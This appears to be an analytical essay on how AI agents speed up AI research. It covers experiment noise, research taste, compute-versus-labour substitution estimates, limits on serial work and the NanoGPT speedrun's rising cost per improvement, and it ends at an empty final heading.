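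Running this test eight times for each of 700 changes would take 5,600 runs. A lab can instead test every change once and give eight more runs only to the 54 or so that look good, which takes about 1,130 runs. The stronger models in Prime Intellect's experiment worked in a similar way, testing borderline results on three seeds and using eight only when they had good reason. Many agents also discovered that two runs on the same seed differ much less than runs on different seeds, so they could detect smaller improvements with the same number of runs by comparing two recipes on a shared seed.

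Small improvements take many runs to confirm. If one run's result varies with standard deviation s, and the lab wants a true improvement of size d to equal two standard errors of the difference between two recipes, each recipe needs about 8 × (s/d)² runs. An improvement of size s takes eight runs of each recipe, and an improvement half that size takes 32. So as a lab uses up its large gains, it needs more runs to identify each of the small ones that remain, even if it is as good as ever at thinking of them.

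Noise also reduces the gain from picking the single best-scoring idea. For normally distributed ideas, the winner's expected true quality is the figure in the table multiplied by ρ (rho), the correlation between an idea's test result and its true quality. When noise varies as much as true quality does, ρ is 0.71, and the best-scoring of 1,000 ideas is on average 2.29 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.24. Testing about 56 ideas without noise would give the same expected quality.

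The same effect probably inflates Prime Intellect's ranking of models. For most models, the company launched at least three runs and continued the best one if it looked promising after a day. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than a typical run, so the published results partly reflect luck.

### Gains that vanish at a larger scale

Labs test most ideas on small models because large experiments cost far more, and some gains disappear when the model grows. Karpathy expects frontier labs to set many agents to work on small models and promote the most promising ideas to increasingly large models. Some ideas fail at each promotion. If one small experiment in 35 succeeds and half of the successes survive each of three promotions, a lab needs 280 small experiments for every change that reaches the main model.

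The formula for noise also applies here, but ρ is now the correlation between an idea's effect on a small model and its effect on a large one. At a correlation of 0.5, the idea that performs best out of 1,000 on small models is expected to be only 1.62 standard deviations above average on a large one. A lab could do about as well by testing 12 ideas directly at full scale. Repeating the small tests does not solve this, because the idea that consistently performs best on small models may not be the best on large ones.

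Karpathy's 20 changes carried over from a model with 12 layers to one with 24, but the larger model is still tiny by the standards of a frontier lab. *nanochat* puts the cost of training a model of that class at about $48. Karpathy's agent only had to understand 630 lines of code, and he acknowledged that the work gets much more complex at scale.

Anthropic had less success with an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Anthropic's agents closed 97% with 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of compute, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Counting only the small experiments would therefore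 have greatly overestimated the progress.

### Choosing what to test

When gains stack, the expected number of useful changes is n × h, the number of experiments times the hit rate, so doubling either one has the same effect. The autoresearch agent could have found 40 useful changes by running 1,400 experiments at its old hit rate, or 700 at twice that rate. Either way, if the gains did not overlap, training time would have fallen by about 21% instead of 11%. Doubling the hit rate would have needed no extra compute for experiments.

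Researchers call the skill of choosing experiments "research taste". When successes are rare, a small improvement in taste can raise the hit rate a lot. If the effects of ideas are normally distributed and one in 35 helps, improving the average idea by a third of a standard deviation doubles the hit rate. Taste may be worth even more when a lab can use only the best idea it finds. At 1,000 experiments, improving the average idea by 0.61 standard deviations gains as much as running 9,000 more experiments.

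The hit rate alone can mislead, because an agent can raise it by proposing safe, tiny adjustments. It also cannot exceed 100%, whereas the number of experiments has no fixed limit.

Some critics thought Karpathy's agent had shown little taste and said he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods for tuning models automatically, mostly by random variation or by imitating evolution. Karpathy replied that one such method, neural architecture search, was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can search the internet. This advantage is plausible, but establishing it would require giving both methods the same number of experiments on the same code, and Kahn reports no such comparison.

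Prime Intellect compared models in this way. Fable 5 and Anthropic's Opus 5 led whether the company gave every model equal time or an equal number of experiments, so their advantage did not come only from running more. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. They differed mainly in how they ran experiments and interpreted the results. Weaker models abandoned a whole family of ideas after a bad result from one random seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice this way. The best models retried failed ideas after the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning an optimiser setting it had already tried under an earlier recipe.

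The agents in the company's May experiment wasted runs on poorly chosen experiments. They often tested a new optimiser without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, so they may have rejected good methods. OpenAI's Codex could spend hours on variations of the same settings. A thousand such runs explore far fewer than a thousand ideas, while the gains in the table assume independent ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve on the baseline.

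*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can recognise good ideas before anyone runs an experiment. Models were shown pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had scored better on benchmarks. Unmodified models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. A system built on GPT-4.1, trained for the task and given a tool for finding papers, was right 77% of the time. On ideas about language processing it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts. On unpublished ideas its accuracy was 63.6%. These results suggest that training can improve this part of research taste, but published ideas have usually worked at least once, while most of the ideas a lab has to sort through won't work.

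More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took what turned out to be a detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

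Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so, as it points out, these percentages do not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The rise between the two models is more informative, although with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Many of the sessions also concerned questions such as why a training run kept crashing, and finding the cause of a crash is a different skill from knowing which new training method will work on a much larger model.

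### OpenAI's record number of experiments

The most direct evidence that a frontier lab is running more experiments comes from OpenAI, where the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The number rose as researchers used Codex more, but OpenAI cautions that its available compute has also grown significantly since 2025, so the agents may not have caused the whole increase. The company also does not expect its overall progress to increase as fast as the number of experiments.

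OpenAI published no figure for the gain per experiment, so the record number of experiments is compatible with very different outcomes. If experiments per person doubled while the hit rate and the size of each gain stayed the same, each person would contribute twice as much improvement. But if experiments became easier to run and researchers began testing ideas they would previously have dismissed, the hit rate could fall by half and cancel the increase. Testing those ideas might still be sensible, since an experiment that takes almost no human effort is worth running even if it is unlikely to succeed, as long as chips are available.

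Public discoveries offer a rough outside check. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of discovery, especially since January 2026. It found that discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results, but not dramatically for optimisations. The mathematics of search may help explain the difference, because an optimisation usually has to beat the best existing method, while every new vulnerability counts however many have already been found. METR's data cover only public discoveries, and METR considers it quite plausible that AI labs are making others they do not disclose.

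## How compute and waiting time limit extra researchers

An AI lab that adds researchers without adding chips has less computing power for each of them. Suppose ten researchers share enough compute for 100 experiments a month. If the lab hires ten more, it can still run only 100. Twenty people can think of more ideas and spend longer choosing which to test, but the second ten add less than the first ten did.

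Using AI agents instead of people makes the compute shortage worse, because chips running agents can't run experiments at the same time. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, which are presumably higher than its own costs.

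### What labs spend on people, experiments and final runs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without the Hailuo model family, whose training cost is very uncertain. Experiments make up a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

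Staff costs are harder to find. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's projections that December. R&D compute took $4.1 billion and serving customers took $2.7 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Even if all of that went to staff, Anthropic spent about 1.4 times as much on R&D compute.

The balance has since moved further towards research compute. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of this went on training, research and internal use. A year earlier, the share was about half. Anthropic doesn't break down this share, which includes running Claude for its own staff, so we can't tell how much it spends on experiments.

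Compute is also growing fast. Anthropic's spending on it rises about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In the short run, though, a lab has to work with roughly the chips it has. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If a new model makes a lab's agents much more useful, the lab gains the extra labour long before it receives any extra chips ordered in response.

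### How well labour can replace chips

The value of that extra labour depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between labour and experiment compute. The table shows how much effective research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed. It uses the CES formula, which Kwa applied to code, and gives both inputs equal weight.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
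|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.61 | 35 | no ceiling |

When σ is below 1, the exponent ρ in the formula is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the compute term, so effort can't rise above 0.5^(1/ρ) times its old level. At a σ of 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Tom Davidson uses the same ρ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and gets a maximum of about 30 times the current pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

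The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) used patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to measure output, and estimated an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between capital and labour in American research as a whole. With equal weights, the ceiling would be 5 if σ is 0.7 and 16 if σ is 0.8. But if labour only doubles, every σ from 0.5 upwards gives nearly the same result. A lab could therefore track its output through several doublings of labour and still not know how much a hundredfold increase would raise it.

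### Two estimates from the labs' own spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI labs specifically. Their data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. They report 27 observations, one per company per year, but the periods they list add up to 25.

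They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff, and training compute from Epoch AI's records of notable models. Wages came from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job adverts, news reports and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rate for the chips each company was probably using that year. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

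To get from these data to σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that each lab buys whichever mix of staff and compute gets its research done most cheaply. This gives the equation:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

If compute can easily replace labour, a lab will respond to cheaper chips by buying far more compute per employee. The labs did this, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour (σ) is 2.58. At that value, each doubling of wages relative to the price of compute goes with about six times as much research compute per employee.

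The second model changes what the compute is for. Labs need to test ideas on models close to the size of their best ones, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for:

E = x × K/T

T is the compute a lab uses for training, and x is the gain from extrapolating from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. In this model a lab that triples its research compute gets no additional experiments if its training runs triple too. The equation they estimate gains one more term:

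ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1−σ) × ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour would add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

The two models give different results because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. Labs bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, as happens when one input can replace another. Experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. The share that labs spent on experiments also rose, as happens when buyers can't do without something that is getting more expensive.

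Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried. That is true of the second model, where σ never rises above 0.13, but the first model is less consistent. Its σ stays above 2 when they drop the 2024 data or use only DeepMind's, but falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they use only data from 2020 onwards. Calculating compute prices another way lowers it to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

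The assumption about research compute is more questionable. The earlier paper assumes that research used a third as much compute as training, but Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that everything except the final training runs cost about nine times as much as those runs. The two figures may differ only because they use different definitions of research and training. An error in the ratio affects only the constant in the equation if the true ratio stayed the same, but it would distort both estimates if the ratio changed over the decade.

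For the second model, even a perfectly constant ratio is awkward. If K is always T/3, the number of experiments never changes in the data, and T appears on both sides of the equation. Subtracting ln T from both sides leaves:

−ln H = σ × ln(w/r) − σ × ln T + constant

This is a relationship between headcount, prices and the size of training runs, with no separate information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The overlap also weakens their main argument against the first model. They argue that if that model were correct, adding T to the equation should not have changed σ. But any error in the training compute figures would appear on both sides of the equation, which could change σ even if the first model were right.

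### Whether the last dollar is equally useful everywhere

Both estimates assume that labs choose the cheapest mix of chips and staff, so that the last dollar spent on either brings the same research progress. Otherwise, a lab could do better by moving money from one to the other. One can object that labs were never free to choose this way, because chips were often scarce and few people could do frontier research at any salary. If a lab buys what it can get, its spending is weak evidence of how well one input replaces the other.

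However, the method relies on changes in the mix of chips and staff. If the last dollar spent on chips had always been twice as productive as the last dollar spent on staff, the factor of two would be absorbed into the constant and the estimate of σ would stay the same. A gap that grew or shrank could still bias the estimate in either direction. If chip shortages got worse while the listed price fell, labs bought less compute than they wanted at that price, and the true σ is higher than the estimate. If researchers became harder to hire, labs may have bought chips because they couldn't hire enough people, in which case the true σ is lower.

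Whitfill and Wu also reran both models using only the part of the price ratio predicted by local wages for skilled workers, which a single lab barely influences. The estimates of σ were 2.77 and 0.13. This addresses the possibility that a lab's own research productivity drives its wages, but it can't show that labs could hire and buy freely. With so few companies and such different estimates, the data don't even settle whether σ is above or below 1.

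### From researcher uplift to overall speed-up

Forecasters who want a single number usually take a middle course and set σ at 1. Kwa does so when he converts researcher uplift into a speed-up for the whole lab, with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research:

overall speed-up = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here is the researcher uplift, and compute is the factor by which the lab's computing power has grown. If compute is unchanged, the compute term is 1. The uplift of 2.83 that Kwa derived from Anthropic's code then multiplies the lab's progress by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the lab's progress would require an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

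The exponents are a matter of judgement, and nobody has measured them. Setting the exponent on compute at 0.45 means guessing that a lab with a tenth of the compute would progress 2.8 times more slowly. Someone who thought it would progress half as fast would set the exponents at 0.30 for compute and 0.70 for labour, and the same uplift of 2.83 would then speed up progress by a factor of 2.07. Someone who thought progress would be four times slower would get a speed-up of 1.52, and uplift would have to reach 5.7 to double the pace.

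The speedup also depends on σ. If σ were 0.5 and the weights stayed the same, an uplift of 2.83 would make the lab 1.55 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's figure. But doubling the lab's speed would require an uplift of 11, and no uplift could make it more than 2.2 times as fast. So the formula is fairly reliable for the uplifts that labs may have today, but much less reliable for forecasts in which AI takes over all the research.

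Kwa then adds the growth in compute. Tripling compute every year multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year (3^0.45). If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.52, he calculates that progress would be 5.1 times faster. This leaves out any rise in the difficulty of finding improvements and assumes that experiments don't have to get larger. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, if training runs become eight times larger, eight times the compute allows no additional experiments, and the speed-up would fall back to 2.

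### Steps that have to follow one another

Even with unlimited chips, a lab would have to wait for training runs to finish. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and a large run can take months. A lab with enough chips can start a hundred runs on the same day, but it has to run experiments in order when the design of one depends on the result of another.

A project might take ten months, with six spent on thinking and coding and four on runs that must be done one after another. If agents do the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project finishes in 4.6 months, about 2.2 times as fast as before. Infinitely fast agents would cut it to four months, and only shorter or fewer runs could cut it further.

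The standard equation for research puts no limit on the pace of progress. With λ at 0.5, the pace rises with the square root of effort, however large the effort already is. Under this equation, a lab that needs a year to double the quality of its software could do it in an hour with 77 million times the labour (8,760 hours in a year, squared). But an hour isn't long enough to train one large model, let alone to learn from it and train another. Diminishing returns, represented by a λ below 1, raise the amount of labour the lab would need but don't set a minimum time.

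Data from ordinary research can't show where the equation breaks down. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to additional research inputs, but research budgets and staff have grown by a few per cent a year in most fields, never a millionfold at once.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains one possible repair, which it credits to the economist Philip Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers would presumably do the easily divided tasks first, so each further task would be harder to do in parallel. The growth rate of technology could then depend on the logarithm of the number of researchers, S:

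growth rate = θ × ln S

θ is a constant. Going from a thousand researchers to a million multiplies the growth rate by about 32 in the standard equation with λ at 0.5. In the logarithmic version, it only doubles. Even so, the pace still has no upper limit.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, goes further and argues that at any given moment there is a ceiling on how fast progress can be, however many researchers are added. His example is a robot factory whose engineers want to make it more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them, test them, and then probably repeat the process. Better tools could raise the ceiling. For instance, an accurate simulator of the production line could let the engineers test many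 changes at once.

In Trammell's model, effective research effort is the smaller of two quantities: the labour and equipment that a lab has, and the amount that it can use at once. Trammell calls tools that raise the second quantity parallelization technology. For most of history the first quantity was smaller, so economists could ignore the second. If automation makes labour and equipment grow explosively, effective research effort will depend on how fast the amount that a lab can use at once can grow.

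If the ability to work in parallel keeps up with research inputs, the standard equation still holds. If it grows more slowly than the inputs but faster than technology in general, progress can still explode, though later. If it grows only fast enough to support steady exponential progress, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Estimating the returns to research effort, r, from past data can't show which case applies, because limits on parallel work hardly mattered in the past.

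Trammell sees serial experiments as one limit for AI. More chips let a lab run more experiments side by side, but speeding up a single chain of dependent steps requires better technology, such as faster chips. Coordination is another limit, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they produce different plans and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr together.

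Unlike people, new copies of an agent can start with everything their predecessors knew and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers a lab can use at once. He also notes that AI systems could improve in research taste, which would speed up research even if their number stayed the same. His argument is therefore about the long run, and he still thinks automation will probably lead to an explosion in technology.

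The size of the ceiling is unknown. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and measuring how far each group gets. This would distinguish the losses due to working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Time is also central to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which uses the term "generation time" for the length of one cycle of AI helping to build better AI.

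### How far small experiments can stand in for large ones

Researchers could get around much of the compute limit if they could predict the results of large experiments from small, quick ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, x represents how well this works. They show that a fixed x has no effect on their estimate of σ, but if AI agents were better than people at extrapolating, x would rise as the agents improved. Suppose agents could learn as much from a run a ten-thousandth of the frontier size as people learn from a run a thousandth of the size. A lab using those agents could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips, and the runs would usually finish sooner.

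The spending figures suggest that labs already depend heavily on small runs. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute budget, so the rest would have paid for all of that year's final runs only about nine more times, and some of it went on other things, such as synthetic data. A company that tests many hundreds of ideas a year must therefore be testing most of them at a small fraction of full size. That undermines the strictest reading of the second model, in which only experiments near the frontier count.

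Small runs may still miss the ideas that matter most. Some gains vanish as models grow, while other methods may look useless until a lab tries them with a lot of compute. A team from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature and ran its own small tests. It reported in Epoch AI's newsletter that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the largest algorithmic advances of the past, and couldn't simply scale them up from smaller versions. If that pattern continues, a lab with abundant labour and few chips would keep finding modest improvements but miss the big ones. However, the past may be a poor guide, since human researchers had less reason to look for tests that need little compute than agents with limited chips would.

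OpenAI says compute may become a bigger constraint as other obstacles shrink, and some already are. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding office hours. Once fixed, the experiments presumably compete for chips again.

### When OpenAI moved its chips

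OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 are a rare example of a lab suddenly being unable to use its chips as planned. Astra-class work lost 59.2% of its chips in a week, while the number allocated to other models rose by about 85% of the number lost. OpenAI's percentages imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as many chips as Astra-class work, so total allocation fell by only about 2%.

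So OpenAI's researchers had other work ready for almost all of the freed chips within days, as you would expect if experiments were waiting for compute. OpenAI says colleagues reported finding other uses for the chips, and it concludes that compute "remains valuable and flexible".

The evidence for flexibility is good, but the evidence for value is weaker because an allocation shows only where the chips were used, not how useful the results were. OpenAI was paying for the chips anyway, so any experiment with some value was worth running on them. Researchers had also chosen to use those chips for Astra when they were allowed to, which suggests that they expected less from the alternatives. The shift is compatible with a marginal return to compute that was almost as high as before or close to zero. Distinguishing between these would require measuring how much the shift improved the other models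 that week.

The week was also an unusual baseline. The figures cover only reinforcement learning, and between July 20 and August 6 most Astra-class experiments, measured by chip use, tested new safety and security measures. Some of the chips that moved on August 7 may therefore have come from security testing, which wasn't meant to improve the model. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to slow development by restricting one model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that it came from a safety restriction inside a company that wanted the restriction to work.

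## What each further improvement cost in the NanoGPT speedrun

AI labs don't publish what it costs them to find an improvement, but outsiders can estimate the cost of improvements in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss on held-out web text reaches 3.28. Karpathy's original program took about 45 minutes. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 successive records and brought the time below 90 seconds.

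Jordan, who founded the speedrun, sets its rules in *modded-nanogpt*. Contestants may change the model and the way it learns, but not the training data. They must run a new recipe enough times to show that it didn't reach the target by luck. Each contestant starts from the previous record's code and reruns it for comparison, because rented machines differ slightly in speed. In one case, the previous record's code took 86.74 seconds when rerun and the new version took 86.22, so the official record fell by the same 0.52 seconds, from 86.10 to 85.58.

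Some records came from original research. The third introduced Muon, an optimiser that the developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted. Others applied existing work. Record 12 increased speed by 30%, essentially by switching to a newly released software library. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas and found that imported techniques had made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times, and invented ones 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total speed-up of 31 times.

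The record reached about three minutes in January 2025, hardly moved until July, and then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025). At least one observer had thought the contest was saturated. The contributor who found most of the new improvements did not work in AI and had been studying language models in his free time for about six months. The stall may have reflected a lack of effort more than a lack of ideas, so the dates of the records are a poor guide to how hard the improvements were to find.

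### How METR estimated the hours

In July 2026 METR tried to measure progress against hours of work instead. It interviewed two contributors, who had set 25 records between them, and asked how long they had spent on six of those records.

| Record | Speed-up | Hours spent (contributor's range) | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | 4 |
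| 46 | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

METR used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the effort behind the records across the whole contest. METR gave it the code changes, discussions and timing logs for each record and asked it how long one experienced engineer would have needed to develop the improvement, including dead ends. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1% of improvement.

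For the six records in the interviews, the hours contributors reported totaled 1.58 times the model's estimate, so METR multiplied the estimated hours for the whole contest by that factor. Because the factor comes from only six records, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.07 to 2.62.

After this correction, the 82 records took about 1,650 hours of work. At $150 an hour, which METR chose to match a $300,000 starting salary for a junior AI researcher, that comes to about $250,000. The ends of the confidence interval would give about 1,100 and 2,700 hours.

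### The price of a 1% gain

The cost of each 1% improvement rose sharply around record 19, in January 2025. Before that, each one cost about $200 and took less than an hour and a half of work. Afterwards, each took about 16 hours, at a cost METR rounds to $2,500.

METR says early improvements took little time because contributors could take many techniques from published research. Its estimate doesn't include the time other people had spent inventing those techniques. Even in the model's uncorrected estimates, an imported idea took about two hours per 1% improvement, while an invented one took roughly eight times as long.

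After record 19, contributors cut training time by a further 57% through many small changes, none of which contributed more than 8%. That is equivalent to about 84 successive cuts of 1%. METR's totals imply that this phase cost about $200,000, or about $2,400 per 1% cut, which agrees with METR's rounded figure.

Surprisingly, the cost of a 1% gain then stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the standard equation, with λ at 1 and A as training speed, doubling A multiplies that cost by 2^β. If β were 1, the cost would have risen from $2,500 to $5,000. Since it hardly changed, 2^β must be close to 1, and β close to 0.

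If that continued, halving the training time again would cost as much as the last halving, about 1,100 hours or $170,000.

A constant price for each 1% cut in training time means that the price per second saved rises as runs get shorter. When a run took three minutes, 1% was 1.8 seconds, so each second saved cost about $1,400. When a run took a minute and a half, 1% was 0.9 seconds, so each second saved cost about $2,800. The percentage is more relevant to a lab, because a 1% cut in training time lets the same chips do about 1% more training whatever the starting time.

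### Whether the price was really constant

The evidence that the effort per percent of improvement stayed constant depends mainly on the language model's estimates of effort. These estimates show no trend from earlier to later records, and the average percentage gain per record also stayed flat, so the ratio between them is constant. METR points out that the estimates have a spread of about 8 hours around an average of 13, so the model wasn't giving every record the same number. But if that variation had little to do with the true effort, the errors would average out and the effort per percent of improvement would still look constant.

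Across the six records covered by interviews, the hours contributors reported were only weakly related to the model's estimates. The contributor behind record 46 reported 40 hours of work, much of it reading and experimenting, while the model estimated about 7 from the small code change that resulted. METR's correction factor can't fix this because it is the same for every record. If the model underestimated later records more than earlier ones, the work needed for each further improvement was actually rising. An underestimate that grew by 41% while training speed doubled would be enough to hide a β of 0.5.

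The model might also have erred in the other direction, because METR warned it in the instructions that later records involve more complicated code, which takes longer to understand and modify safely. If that warning changed the model's estimates for later records, it should have raised them.

The interviews alone show no rise in the hours needed per 1% improvement. Records 34, 38 and 43 together took 20 hours per 1%, while records 46, 53 and 58 together took 13. However, individual records ranged from 4 to 53 hours per 1%, so six are far too few to establish a trend. None of the six comes from the first 33 records or the last 24.

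Unpaid thinking time could change the result much more. METR did not include the roughly 500 hours that one interviewee estimated he had spent over a year thinking about ideas and discussing them with other contributors. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that METR counted in the interviews. Including such time would raise the estimated effort per record without changing the trend, provided that contributors always needed about the same amount. If they had to think longer as the obvious ideas ran out, the true effort per record rose.

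METR also leaves out the work behind borrowed research. It believes that the records since January 2025 are mostly original, but it had earlier classified only 33% of the later ones as invented, with the rest importing or adapting ideas from elsewhere. Three of the six records in the interviews were clearly inspired by published research, although they did not show a much better return on the contributors' time than the other three. Contestants can use new papers without doing the research themselves, so their own effort per improvement can stay constant even if the research community as a whole has to work harder for each one.

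The effort needed for each 1% speedup rose sharply at record 19. It increased more than twelvefold from one phase to the next, while typical training speed rose between five- and sixfold. A single curve through both phases would put β at roughly 1.5, which overstates the difficulty of research because it treats the imported ideas as requiring almost no effort. But that figure does describe what a team faces when it runs out of known techniques to copy, and contributors may reach another such point even after a long period in which the effort per 1% stays constant.

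Better tools and growing skill may also have hidden a rise in difficulty. Neither interviewee felt that experience had made improvements quicker to find. They said their intuition and their software for running experiments had improved, but good ideas had become scarcer, which roughly cancelled out the gains. β is meant to measure only this scarcity. If contributors achieved 41% more per hour by the end of the period, a constant number of hours per 1% improvement would imply a β of 0.5. AI tools may have added to this effect. Four records between late 2025 and early 2026 are credited to an AI agent as well as a person, and METR estimated the effort behind them in human hours.

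METR doubts that the cost of each further improvement would stay constant over a wider range. Its evidence for a β near 0 covers a single doubling of speed, and any one of these possible errors could hide a β of 0.5 by growing just 41% over that doubling. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic rise in cost than against a moderate one.

### Time spent on failed ideas

Both interviewees said most of their time went into ideas that failed. For record 34, one of them spent about 20 of his 25 hours studying the validation data and how the model's attention heads behaved before he found something to try. For record 58, a contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only one worked. Once an idea showed promise, finishing it was usually quick. The contributor who led the rapid progress of 2025 recommends testing any plausible idea quickly instead of predicting whether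 it will work, on the view that learning from 20 bad ideas is the best way to reach a good one.

*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen changes as a class project and lowered the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds in May 2026. About a third of the ideas failed after one run, and most of the rest failed later. Several new optimisers needed more than 1,500 training steps to become effective, which was longer than the whole run. Other changes made each step faster but lost the gain because the software took longer to compile.

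Many of the failed changes replaced a part of the recipe that earlier contributors had spent months tuning, so the new part had to beat the old one with little tuning of its own. Successful replacements therefore get harder to find as a recipe improves. The change that worked instead added a small correction to the output of the attention layers. The students' first version applied the correction at a fixed strength and missed the target loss in every run. They then let the model learn a separate strength for each attention head and extended the correction to more layers, which lowered the loss enough to remove 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps. The final change took about 15 lines of code.

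By METR's estimate, a 0.7% improvement should take about 12 hours. The students did not report their hours, but testing a couple of dozen ideas almost certainly took longer. This is weak evidence that improvements are getting harder, because beginners also have to learn how the contest works. One of METR's interviewees spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly for that reason.

Compute was a minor expense for the people METR interviewed. Each spent about $3,000–4,000 on it across all their records, including sponsored compute. For the contributor with 18 records, that is roughly $200 per record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of work at the wage METR used. The interviewees ran most experiments on a single chip and used all eight only for the final tests. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR left compute out of its estimate of human costs.

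### How far the result applies to a frontier lab

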